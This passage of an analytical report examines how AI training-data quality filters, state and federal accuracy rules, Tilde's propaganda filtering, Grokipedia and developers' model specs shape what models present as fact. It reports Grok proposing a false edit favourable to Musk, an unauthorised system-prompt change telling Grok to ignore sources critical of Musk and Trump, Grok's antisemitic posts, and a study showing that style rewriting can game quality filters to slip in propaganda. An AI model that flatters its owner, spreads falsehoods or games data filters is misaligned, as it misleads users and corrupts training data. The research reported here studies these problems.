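The last premise is about state law. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. The state has since revised the act. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the new version, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

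A rule or system has a disparate impact when it produces worse results for one group, even if nobody intended it. The FTC is concerned that a company that fears liability for disparate impact might change its model's outputs to even out the results, which could mean replacing accurate outputs with less accurate ones without telling the consumer. According to the agency's summary, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), this practice may be deceptive even if the company does it to comply with state law. The FTC concludes that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

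This worry is fair in some cases. If two groups repay loans at different rates, and a lender adjusts its predictions so that both groups have the same predicted rate, the predictions will be less accurate for at least one group. People may still favour the adjustment as fairer, but they shouldn't describe the adjusted number as the most accurate forecast.

In other cases the adjustment makes the output more accurate. Suppose 1,000 people leave prison in each of two districts, and 200 in each commit another crime. Police catch 60% of the offenders in the first district and 30% in the second, so the records show 120 arrests in the first and 60 in the second. A model trained on those records will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, although the true rate is 20% in both. If a state law leads the company to close the gap, the model's predictions will match the arrest records less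 well but will correctly rate the two districts as equally risky.

| District | Reoffended | Arrested | Risk learned from arrests | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 of 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 20% |
| Second | 200 of 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 20% |

Whether the original output was "truthful" therefore depends on whether the model is supposed to predict arrests or crimes. The FTC can catch a secret political prompt by comparing a company's promises with the instructions it gives its model. But to say that Colorado forces companies to alter truthful outputs, the agency must first determine that those outputs were truthful.

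Civil rights groups reject the whole argument. The ACLU (2026) calls the draft a thinly veiled attempt to override state law, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), with eight other organisations, asks the FTC to withdraw it. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) defends AI regulation more generally.

Some critics of state AI laws are also unconvinced by the federal approach. In a public comment for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) agree that laws such as Colorado's raise problems for free speech. But they write that "trading many regulators for one" solves nothing if the result still burdens innovation and expression. The International Center for Law & Economics also raises concerns about the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to regulate speech, and about the difficulty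 of applying deception law to generative AI. A regulator can punish a false claim about a product, but a chatbot's answer on abortion or immigration looks more like opinion, which courts usually protect much more strongly.

The proposal may weaken the case against Colorado's law because it lets a company avoid deceiving people by telling them plainly that its model puts some other aim ahead of what they asked for or would expect. A lender could follow Colorado's law, tell applicants that it adjusts its scores to reduce differences between groups, and still satisfy the FTC. If a company can obey both laws, it is harder to argue that one must override the other. The FTC could still argue that Colorado's law interferes with federal aims, but a court would have to decide, and BCLP notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

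## How AI companies' quality filters decide what to keep

European, Chinese and American rules all leave developers to decide which ordinary web pages make good training text. Developers mostly do this with quality filters like the one for Olmo 3, which scores pages by how closely they resemble a reference corpus. They defend these filters by pointing out that models trained on the filtered text do better on standard tests.

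### The GPT-3 filter

OpenAI described an early filter of this kind in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), its paper on GPT-3, a model that led to the first ChatGPT. The filter's main examples of good text were Wikipedia, a set of books, and WebText, which OpenAI had gathered by following links from the discussion site Reddit. A link counted only if its post had at least three "karma", a score based on users' votes, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI used unfiltered pages from Common Crawl as contrasting examples.

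The team then trained a logistic regression classifier, a simple program that counts the words on a page and gives each a weight. Words typical of the good examples tend to get positive weights, and words typical of Common Crawl negative ones. The page's score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

where x₁ is the count of the first word, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. The score lies between 0 and 1 and estimates how likely the page is to have come from the good collections.

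OpenAI did not use a fixed cut-off. For each page it drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which gives mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if

Pareto(α) > 1 − s, with α = 9

The documentation of NumPy, the software library that supplies this function, gives the distribution's density as α/(1 + x)^(α+1). Adding up the density above 1 − s gives the page's chance of survival:

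P(keep) = (2 − s)^−α

*The Pile*, an open dataset, used the same rule with α = 3.

| Score | Chance of survival, α = 9 (GPT-3) | Chance of survival, α = 3 (*The Pile*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 64% | 86% |
| 0.50 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.10 | 0.3% | 15% |

Under OpenAI's rule, a page scoring 0.95 was about 200 times as likely to be kept as one scoring 0.10. Low-scoring pages could still make up a large share of the result if there were enough of them. Given 1,000 pages scoring 0.95 and 100,000 scoring 0.10, the filter would keep about 645 of the high-scoring pages and 310 of the low-scoring ones, so about a third of the pages it kept would be low-scoring.

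Brown and colleagues wanted some pages that did not look like their examples, and they chose 9 to match the spread of scores on WebText. *The Pile* (2021) used 3 because that left the amount of text needed, about 24% of the original. A cut-off can therefore depend on how much text a developer wants as well as on how good the text is.

### Whose writing scored well

OpenAI had published these details, so outsiders could rebuild the filter. Gururangan, Card and colleagues did so in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), using public substitutes for OpenAI's collections. They then used the filter to score 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they are broadly the same kind of writing, and the researchers could match each paper's location with census data.

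Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each difference was small. The average score rose by one percentage point when home values doubled, or when the share of adults with degrees rose by 17 points. Together, the school and area characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than one about food, after adjusting for length and the use of pronouns. Writing "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

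The researchers also scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. They found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). The scores may still differ slightly, but with samples this large, the result implies that the shares of the two groups passing any cut-off would differ by only about two percentage points.

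The ratings apply to outlets rather than articles, and an unreliable outlet may still publish accurate articles. The test therefore shows that the filter could not separate reliable outlets from unreliable ones, but not that it ignores errors. The filter also disagreed with other human judgments of quality. For essays from an English-language exam, the exam question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. The filter also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

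Lucy and colleagues tested more filters on more people in the AboutMe study. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to identify the owner's interests, work and location, and ran ten quality and language filters on another page from the same site. They simulated one rule that kept only the top tenth of pages and another that removed only the bottom tenth. If occupation made no difference, the first rule would keep about 10% of pages from each occupational group, and the second would remove about 10%.

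| Examples of good text | A favoured occupation, with share kept by the strict rule | The least favoured occupation, with share removed by the mild rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (as for GPT-3) | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
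| Wikipedia | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |

These filters select partly by topic. Reddit users share many links about software and games, so a classifier trained on those links gives higher scores to pages by people who work in those fields. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower on average.

The filters did not always favour the powerful. They generally preferred individuals' websites to organisations', and Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP. Removing a page may also be sensible. A home inspector's site, for example, may be mostly advertising, but it might also have some of the best practical writing on damp, which a classifier trained on Wikipedia and Reddit links would not necessarily score highly.

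Filters that don't use a reference corpus also remove some kinds of pages more often than others. A set of simple rules on length, repetition and symbols, first used for DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but only 19% from sites about law. Lucy and colleagues noticed that many fashion and shop pages were product lists whose original content was probably mostly pictures.

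### Grading pages for educational value

Newer filters often start with a language model's ratings of web pages. In 2024 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, released FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and FineWeb-Edu, a smaller selection of educational pages from it. Penedo and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They prompted it to add up points based on how useful a page would be for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels".

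| Point | What the page needs |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information relevant to education, even if mixed with advertising |
| Second | Some elements "pertinent to education", though it may be superficial or disorganised |
| Third | "Key concepts relevant to school curricula", presented coherently |
| Fourth | High value for teaching up to grade-school level, in a clear and consistent style, like a textbook chapter |
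| Fifth | "Outstanding in its educational value", easy to follow and free of non-educational content |

The model then justifies its grade in up to 100 words. The developers did not ask it to check whether the page is accurate, though Llama might mark down a page with an obvious mistake because it associates education with being right. The developers specified school-level material to stop the model from favouring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers. A correct but difficult page can therefore get a lower grade than a simpler one with an error.

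To avoid running such a large model on every page, the team trained a much smaller one to copy its grades. They used 410,000 graded pages for training and the rest for testing, and treated Llama's grades as the correct answers. On the test pages, the small model scored 82% on F1, a measure that combines how many of its selections were correct with how many of the suitable pages it found.

The team kept pages with a grade of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of FineWeb. They then trained otherwise identical models on FineWeb and on this filtered set, FineWeb-Edu. Training on FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model knew more of the material on these exams, even though nobody had checked the pages.

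The model also became worse at predicting tweets. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 247 to 575 on tweets classed as African American English and from 99 to 192 on tweets classed as white-aligned English. The filter also raised the share of pages on history, culture and politics and lowered the share on business, finance and law.

### Explanations from Reddit

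The other widely copied filter came from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024). The project applied different filters to a shared pool of web text, trained the same model with the same recipe on each filtered dataset, and compared the resulting models on up to 53 tests.

Their best filter is a small classifier like GPT-3's, but trained on different examples of good text. These examples made up half of its roughly 400,000 training documents and came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask for simple explanations. The other half were random web pages that had already passed basic cleaning. The developers kept the 10% of pages that the classifier scored highest.

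With these examples, the resulting model scored 41.0 on a core set of 22 tests, compared with 37.5 for the model from a mix resembling GPT-3's. On MMLU, the first model scored 29.2% and the second scored 24.4%, which is about what guessing would achieve.

This filter has no written criterion, so its examples define quality. Reddit users' votes helped choose those examples for both GPT-3 and DataComp-LM, but neither group of developers chose Reddit voters for their judgment about facts. Gururangan and colleagues cite a survey in which 43% of Reddit users in 2016 called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. This does not show that either filter leans left, since votes on topics such as why the sky is blue probably have little to do with politics.

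Changing a classifier's examples can also change which subjects it scores highly. GPT-3's mix favoured news sites, but *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that a classifier trained on DataComp-LM's examples may give news articles lower scores because they are not written as questions and answers.

### What developers use now and what they publish

Both filters have spread to other projects. Ettinger and colleagues largely followed DataComp-LM's cleaning steps for Olmo 3, and *GneissWeb* (2025) uses DataComp-LM's classifier alongside one trained partly on pages that a language model had graded as educational. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (September 2026) still describes DataComp-LM's filter as efficient and strong.

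The FineWeb-Edu prompt has been adapted for other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) changes it only by adding information about the language. A German project, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), uses the prompt with the same cut-off of 3 and adds its own grades for coherence and information value. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) adapts it for Hindi. The original prompt refers to "school curricula" without specifying a country, so what counts as school material depends on the grading model.

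The same cut-off can also have different effects in other languages. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a grade of 3 or more to about 10% of random Portuguese pages. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish model, first tried a cut-off of 3 on its own scale. It lowered the cut-off to 2 after a check showed that most pages with a score of 2 were genuine news, stock-market reports, recipes and articles.

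Some developers have added human judgment or a mention of facts to their quality filters. The Arabic project *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared its classifiers with labels from human annotators. A grading prompt in *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) gives a point for "factual or instructional content". "Factual" seems to describe a kind of writing, since the prompt includes no instruction to check claims.

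Most of these accounts describe open datasets or smaller models, so they can't show which filters the strongest commercial models use. Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies often treat their selection methods as "closely guarded trade secrets". They reported that Meta and Microsoft had used educational classifiers to select training data for Llama 3 and Phi-3 but had not released the data. Li and colleagues found that the documentation for the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models gave at most a coarse description of the training data.

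OpenAI seems to have become less open. In 2020 it published the rule its filter used to decide which documents to keep, including the value of the parameter α. In 2024, Lucy and colleagues cited a 2023 OpenAI report as an example of documentation too vague to reproduce the filtering. To repeat the school newspaper study on a current commercial model, outsiders would need the examples or the grading prompt, the name of the grading model, and the cut-off. The list of web domains that the EU requires includes none of these.

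### Changing the style and keeping the facts

Companies have at least one good reason to keep their filters secret, since people who know what a filter rewards can write for it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, showed how easy this could be. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same, then scored both versions with three educational filters.

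All three filters gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. With FineWeb-Edu's filter, the mean rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% or 7% of pages (the paper gives both figures) went from failing to passing. With one of the other filters, over 7% did. These numbers are approximate because the rewriting model may have changed some of the content by mistake. According to the paper, someone could use the same method to get propaganda into a corpus.

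Part of the problem comes from the model that supplied the original grades. Three students independently graded 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Their experiment keeps the facts the same and changes the style. The reverse would be just as useful for judging accuracy. It would change one important fact in each of several thousand good pages and test whether the scores fall. No one seems to have published such a test since 2025, and the comparison of news outlets by Gururangan and colleagues remains the closest to it.

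Evidence is also missing on how quality filters affect the political leaning of training data. Ceron and colleagues measured the leaning of documents in several training datasets, but isolating a filter's effect would require measuring the same pool of pages before and after filtering. The increase in pages on history, culture and politics in FineWeb-Edu suggests that a general quality filter can change how much political text a model is trained on, even if the filter has no rule about politics. The increase does not show which side benefits.

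### Better scores on which tests?

Developers can reply that they are trying to build useful models, not measure truth, so they choose the filter whose models get the best results. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models to compare their choices, and Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgments of quality were of limited value for choosing training data. If a page that looks poor to a human reader helps a model answer more questions correctly, the developer has a good reason to keep it.

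On this view, data is "high quality" if models trained on it do well on a particular set of tests. Developers choose those tests, usually from ones that academics and other laboratories have already written. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues chose eight, looking for tests on which small models beat random guessing, improved steadily during training, and got similar scores when trained on different samples of the same data. Li and colleagues chose their 22 core tests partly because the scores varied little.

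These requirements are sensible for a small experiment, but they limit what developers can learn. A test of how well a model handles disputed casualty figures would probably be too hard for a small model, so the test wouldn't meet the first requirement. FineWeb's eight tests cover common sense, school science and academic subjects, but not the common misconceptions that TruthfulQA covers.

The tests can also favour a filter that selects material similar to their questions. The FineWeb-Edu team used a prompt asking for school-level teaching material, and the biggest gain they reported was on school science questions. They chose a cut-off of 3 because it gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and reasoning and other tests, such as HellaSwag, where models choose a sensible ending for an everyday description. To judge that balance, they had to decide how much to value each kind of test.

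*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compared several filters by average benchmark score. A filter using DataComp-LM's examples gave 51.4%, while benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR) gave 53.8%. BETR favours pages that resemble benchmark questions, so its higher score is weak evidence that those pages are better for anything else.

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) found that filtering too aggressively with GPT-3's keep rule made models worse on other tasks. It tested the rule at different levels of strictness, using models of 1.3 billion parameters and the same amount of text each time. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto write in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) that the 2021 paper suggested Goodhart's law as a possible cause. This is the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. They also cite a 2025 study by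 Saada and colleagues in which a quality classifier improved benchmark scores without improving the model's ability to predict high-quality text.

Mohri and colleagues question whether large models need filters. They took a random sample of Common Crawl containing 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions, including one with DataComp-LM's filter. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text if they trained on it for long enough. The researchers predict from these and larger experiments that training on the full pool of 240 trillion tokens could produce a better model than training on a filtered version once a developer uses about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

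If Mohri and colleagues are right, filters mainly save computing power, and developers may loosen them as computing gets cheaper. But they measured prediction error and performance on standard benchmarks, not whether models repeat false claims. They acknowledge that false text written to look like good text could do harm, though they did not find much of it in Common Crawl. Current quality filters would offer little protection against such text because they give high scores to pages that look like good text.

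## When developers remove or rewrite contested content

Quality filters can change how much political text a corpus contains without anyone making a political decision, but some developers make such decisions openly. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, deleted Russian web pages on subjects where it expected state propaganda. Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would use a model to rewrite human knowledge and then train on the result. Other developers have published instructions on how their models should present contested facts. These instructions mainly affect post-training.

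### How Tilde filtered Russian text

TildeOpen is a 30-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, built to work equally well in many European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe two steps they took against Russian state propaganda.

In the first step, the developers removed whole web domains, regardless of language. They used public blocklists, their own lists, and decisions by two authorities. Since March 2022, the Council of the European Union, where member governments sit, has banned the broadcast and distribution of several Russian state-controlled outlets. Latvia's media regulator, the National Electronic Mass Media Council, has restricted access to further domains. The developers also count the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, among the sanctioned sources.

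The second step applied only to Russian. After using the blocklists, the team still found strongly anti-Western text and propaganda against Ukraine, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that identifies topics by grouping words that tend to appear in the same documents. They then removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters, about 5% of the Russian documents.

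The final corpus has 77.5 billion tokens of Russian. If the deleted documents were about as long as the others, the team removed around 4 billion tokens, equal to about two-fifths of its Latvian text before any repetition.

Their main argument for the second step is about censorship. Under a Russian law of March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, and a law from that December widened the restrictions on "LGBT propaganda". Russian pages on these subjects tend to give the state's view because people risk punishment for disagreeing publicly. As with China's censored press, agreement among such pages is poor evidence that they are right.

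The authors add that text in their other languages comes from places where people can and do express different views on these topics. That is less true of some of the 34 languages. Hungary, for example, passed a law in 2021 restricting what minors may see about homosexuality. But Russia's penalties for opposing the war are much harsher than anything in the EU, so there is a reasonable case for treating Russian differently.

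### A legal duty or an editorial choice

Bergmanis and colleagues write that complying with the domain restrictions is "a legal obligation and not a research decision or an editorial choice". This is less clear than they suggest, because the EU measure, as they describe it, bans broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content. Republishing the articles in an open dataset might well count as distributing them. Training on them and releasing only the model is different, unless the model reproduces the articles.

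Tilde tested whether its model reproduced training documents, mainly because of copyright. The team gave the model the first half of each of 965 documents and compared what it wrote next with the real second half. They concluded that the risk of word-for-word copying was low. This helps Tilde on copyright, and it also weakens the argument that training on a banned article amounts to distributing it.

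The authors also believe nobody had filtered training data for Russian state propaganda in this way before. If the law required such filtering, other European developers who trained on similar web collections after March 2022 may have broken the law, though the authors do not suggest this. They state that the Latvian regulator's decisions bind the whole EU, although a national regulator's orders normally apply only in its own country. Even on the widest reading, the duty would not cover Tilde's own blocklists or the topic filter.

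A cautious company could still reasonably exclude the sanctioned outlets. Official lists also have an advantage over a private one, because a publisher can challenge them. The broadcaster RT France did so, and the EU's General Court ruled against it in July 2022.

A sanctions list names publishers rather than individual false statements, so a developer who uses one to filter training data also removes accurate material, such as a correct football score on a banned site. Authorities may also act against an outlet for reasons other than falsehood. In December 2022 the Latvian regulator cited national security when it revoked the licence of TV Rain, an independent Russian channel that had moved to Riga and opposed the war in Ukraine. Revoking a broadcasting licence is different from blocking a website, but a developer who uses a regulator's decisions as a guide to accuracy may also be adopting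 its judgments about security.

The team was more trusting about copyright. It did not crawl the web itself and relied on the makers of its web datasets to have honored site owners' opt-out requests.

### What else a topic filter removes

Latent Dirichlet allocation ignores word order. A report that Russian soldiers killed civilians in Bucha uses many of the same words as a report denying it, so the method would probably put both in the same cluster. A filter based on these clusters could also delete an advice page for gay teenagers, a historian's account of Stalin's prison camps, or articles from Meduza, an independent Russian-language news site based in Riga.

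Suppose a cluster on the war contains 900 pages that follow the government's line and 100 that contradict it. Deleting the cluster removes all 1,000. A filter that checked each page for propaganda, and was right about 90% of each kind, would leave 90 of each, raising the share of dissenting pages from 10% to 50%. However, somebody would have to decide which pages were propaganda, and the team would have to defend each decision. Deleting the whole cluster is cheaper and spares the developer that work.

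Dissenting pages are especially valuable where censorship makes them rare. Russians could argue more freely about politics and history before 2022. Web collections of this kind include pages from that time, and the filter probably removed many of them too.

Bergmanis and colleagues report the share of documents removed, but not how many of these were false, true or critical of the government. They acknowledge that such strict filtering may lose social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. They ran no systematic test of political bias and warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. It is therefore unknown whether the filter achieved its aim.

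The developers give fair reasons for the missing bias tests. Few such tests exist in languages such as Latvian or Estonian, translated American ones would measure American stereotypes, and the cost of training ruled out meaningful comparisons between versions of the model. But checking the deleted pages doesn't require training a model. Russian speakers could read 400 of them, chosen at random, and estimate to within about five percentage points the share that contradicted the state's line.

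The loss may be smaller than it looks, because the model can still learn about the war from Ukrainian, Polish and English text. Some of that knowledge should carry over when a user asks in Russian, though the paper does not test how much. Text in other languages is a weaker substitute for what Russians have written about their history, their government and each other.

### Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

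Tilde left out text it expected to contain falsehoods, whereas Elon Musk proposed replacing such text with corrected versions. On 21 June 2025 he wrote that xAI would use the next version of its model, Grok, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then "retrain on that" (post reproduced in VOI's *Elon Musk Announces Plans To Use Grok 3.5 To Re-investigate Human Knowledge*). According to Business Today (2025), he also invited users to submit "divisive facts" for training, meaning claims that were politically incorrect but, in his view, true.

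Rewriting training text is not unusual. When Tan and colleagues at Meta had a model rewrite passages, they told the judging model to assume the human original was accurate. Musk's plan would let Grok change the original's claims. Grok would then be checking the text largely against what it had already learned, much of it presumably from the same web that Musk called garbage.

A model that corrects more errors than it adds could still cause a problem. Websites usually get different things wrong, but a single model rewriting all of them would tend to repeat its own mistakes. This kind of consistent error misled Krestnikov's small models.

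Who controls the rewriting also matters. The Decoder reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt so that Grok would ignore sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and said it was unauthorised.

xAI does not seem to have published any evidence that it retrained a model on a rewritten corpus. What it did release, on 27 October 2025, was Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. It offers some evidence of what such a rewrite might look like.

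### How Grok writes and corrects Grokipedia

xAI has not disclosed how it produces the articles. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, found one published article that still contained Grok's calls to outside tools, which suggests that it looks up sources while writing. Much of the first version came straight from Wikipedia. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of the 885,279 articles available at launch, and 56% carried a notice that Grokipedia had adapted them from Wikipedia.

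Grok was more likely to rewrite articles on disputed subjects. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, counted an article as rewritten if it lacked that notice. They found that Grok more often rewrote pages with many references and pages where Wikipedia's editors had recently been undoing each other's changes. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 93% of articles on topics Wikipedia lists as controversial lacked the notice, compared with about 44% of all articles. But Hadad and colleagues found that the two encyclopedias mostly agreed on who did what to whom, and differed more in tone and emphasis.

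Readers cannot edit Grokipedia directly, but they can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) report that Grok typically took about three minutes to decide in the first few months. Grok's automated editors also submitted 58% of the edit requests in their sample. Columbia Journalism Review reports that on 31 January 2026 Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files on Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him, although a batch released the day before mentioned him several times.

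Grok stopped processing suggestions in late April 2026. By August, DiResta and Robertson counted 13,002 suggestions waiting for review, including requests to add that Musk's company SpaceX had listed its shares in June. The public log had also become unreliable after a mass rewrite in March, showing some accepted corrections as rejected even though the articles still contained them. Grok resumed processing suggestions in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026).

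### Sources, errors and political slant

Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the two encyclopedias' citations using a list in which Wikipedia's editors rate sources they have often argued about.

| Editors' rating of the source | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

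Most citations in both encyclopedias are to sources the list does not rate. Musk rejects Wikipedia's judgment of the media, so this comparison alone could mean only that Grokipedia follows different rules. But a separate set of scores, which combines ratings from several groups of experts, gave a similar result, with 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 21% of Grokipedia's in the better categories. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times. Triedman works part-time for an arm of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, though the researchers published their data for others to check.

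They also found 1,050 citations to conversations with Grok. In one, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. A claim from Grok's reply then appeared near the start of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article, with the conversation cited as its source. Grok also writes the articles and reviews any corrections to them.

Saeed and Razniewski rated 79.1% of what they checked in Grokipedia as true and 1.8% as false, compared with 86.0% and 0.8% for their own AI-written encyclopedia. Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him but judged only seven to be pure inventions (*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, 2026). A second article merged him with a baseball manager of the same name. He still thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia's ability to find obscure details and add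 balance. His Wikipedia article had no errors but also no criticism of his work.

The best evidence on political slant comes from *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), in which four models rated the neutrality of both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of governments. On average, the models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 30% of the Wikipedia articles as biased. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians on the economic right and more critical of those who support LGBT equality, while Wikipedia's slightly favoured supporters of LGBT equality. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral, though the difference in Grok's ratings was small.

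Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's own policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When they removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. They did not compare the ratings with human ones, which is a bigger weakness. The models agreed on which encyclopedia was less neutral, but Claude rated only 25% of articles as neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% that way.

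Other AI systems already use Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, a marketing data company, that found about 356,000 references to it in chatbots and AI search tools, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia. In a Guardian test described by Gizmodo, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on obscure topics but not on topics where Grokipedia was known for misleading claims. This may still be a problem, because people are less likely to notice an error on an obscure topic.

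These citations show that chatbots find Grokipedia when they search the web, not that developers have trained on it. But it could easily end up in a training corpus. Triedman and Mantzarlis have put almost all of its first version online for download, and quality filters that favor Wikipedia-like writing would probably score its articles highly. Other companies could therefore end up training on Grokipedia even if xAI never does.

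### Instructions for contested facts

In post-training, a developer can teach a model how to present a disputed claim instead of deleting it. OpenAI does this partly through its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the Model Spec* that it intended the people who create its post-training data to use the document as a guide. In the first version, from 2024, OpenAI told models to assume an objective point of view, express uncertainty and not try to change anyone's mind.

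A later version has a section called "Seek the truth together", which OpenAI summarises as avoiding "steering users with an agenda" and being objective by default. Under the rule on objectivity, a model should describe the significant views on a question and give each attention according to how well reliable sources support it. This treats how settled a question is as a matter of degree. The view that the Earth is round gets nearly all the attention. In 1985, the bacterial theory of ulcers would have received a little, with a note that few doctors accepted it.

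The rule still depends on which sources count as reliable. If one annotator took a war's death toll from a health ministry, another from an army and a third from the United Nations, all three could believe they were following the instructions.

Users and developers can also switch the rule off. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the rules that apply at user level, so a campaign could ask for a one-sided speech. OpenAI prefers to leave many such choices to others. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if OpenAI's models obeyed only instructions the company considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Factual questions are harder to leave to others. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism and gives no other instructions, the model still needs a default answer.

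Anthropic has trained its Claude models to be "politically even-handed", as Vlahos and colleagues note. In a November 2025 post on political bias, Anthropic said it wanted Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Using consensus to separate settled questions from disputed ones means someone has to decide whose agreement counts, a difficulty also raised by "mainstream perception" in China's standards. Anthropic's wording does at least separate disagreement about evidence from disagreement about values.

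xAI took a different approach to sources. In July 2025 its published system prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the second instruction within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. OpenAI's rule gives established news organisations more weight if they count as reliable, while xAI's gave their opinions less. Two models could each follow their instructions perfectly and still disagree about whether a question was settled.

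Tests of political bias have the same problem. In October 2025 OpenAI published one that never defines "bias", according to the news report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*. The test instead checks for behaviours such as expressing personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering contested topics from only one side. To check for the last of these, someone first has to decide which topics are contested. If the testers counted the cause of recent global warming as contested, a model would lose marks for saying plainly that humans are responsible.

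## How neutral wording can carry political commitments

Rules about accuracy differ in the standard they set, the record used as a reference, who decides whether the standard is met, how that is tested, and what happens to whoever fails the test.

| Body | Criterion | Reference record | Adjudicator | Test | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | Data represent the true value | The user's choice | The user | Share of items that match | None |
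| EU, Article 10 | Free of errors and complete, as far as possible, for the system's purpose | Not named | Usually the company; a national authority may inspect | European standard still in draft | Fines, once the rule applies |
| China, GB/T 45654 | Few "illegal and unhealthy" texts; outputs that fit "mainstream perception" | On political subjects, current law and policy | The company, then the regulator | Samples of at least 4,000 items, 96% of which must pass | Suspension of the service |
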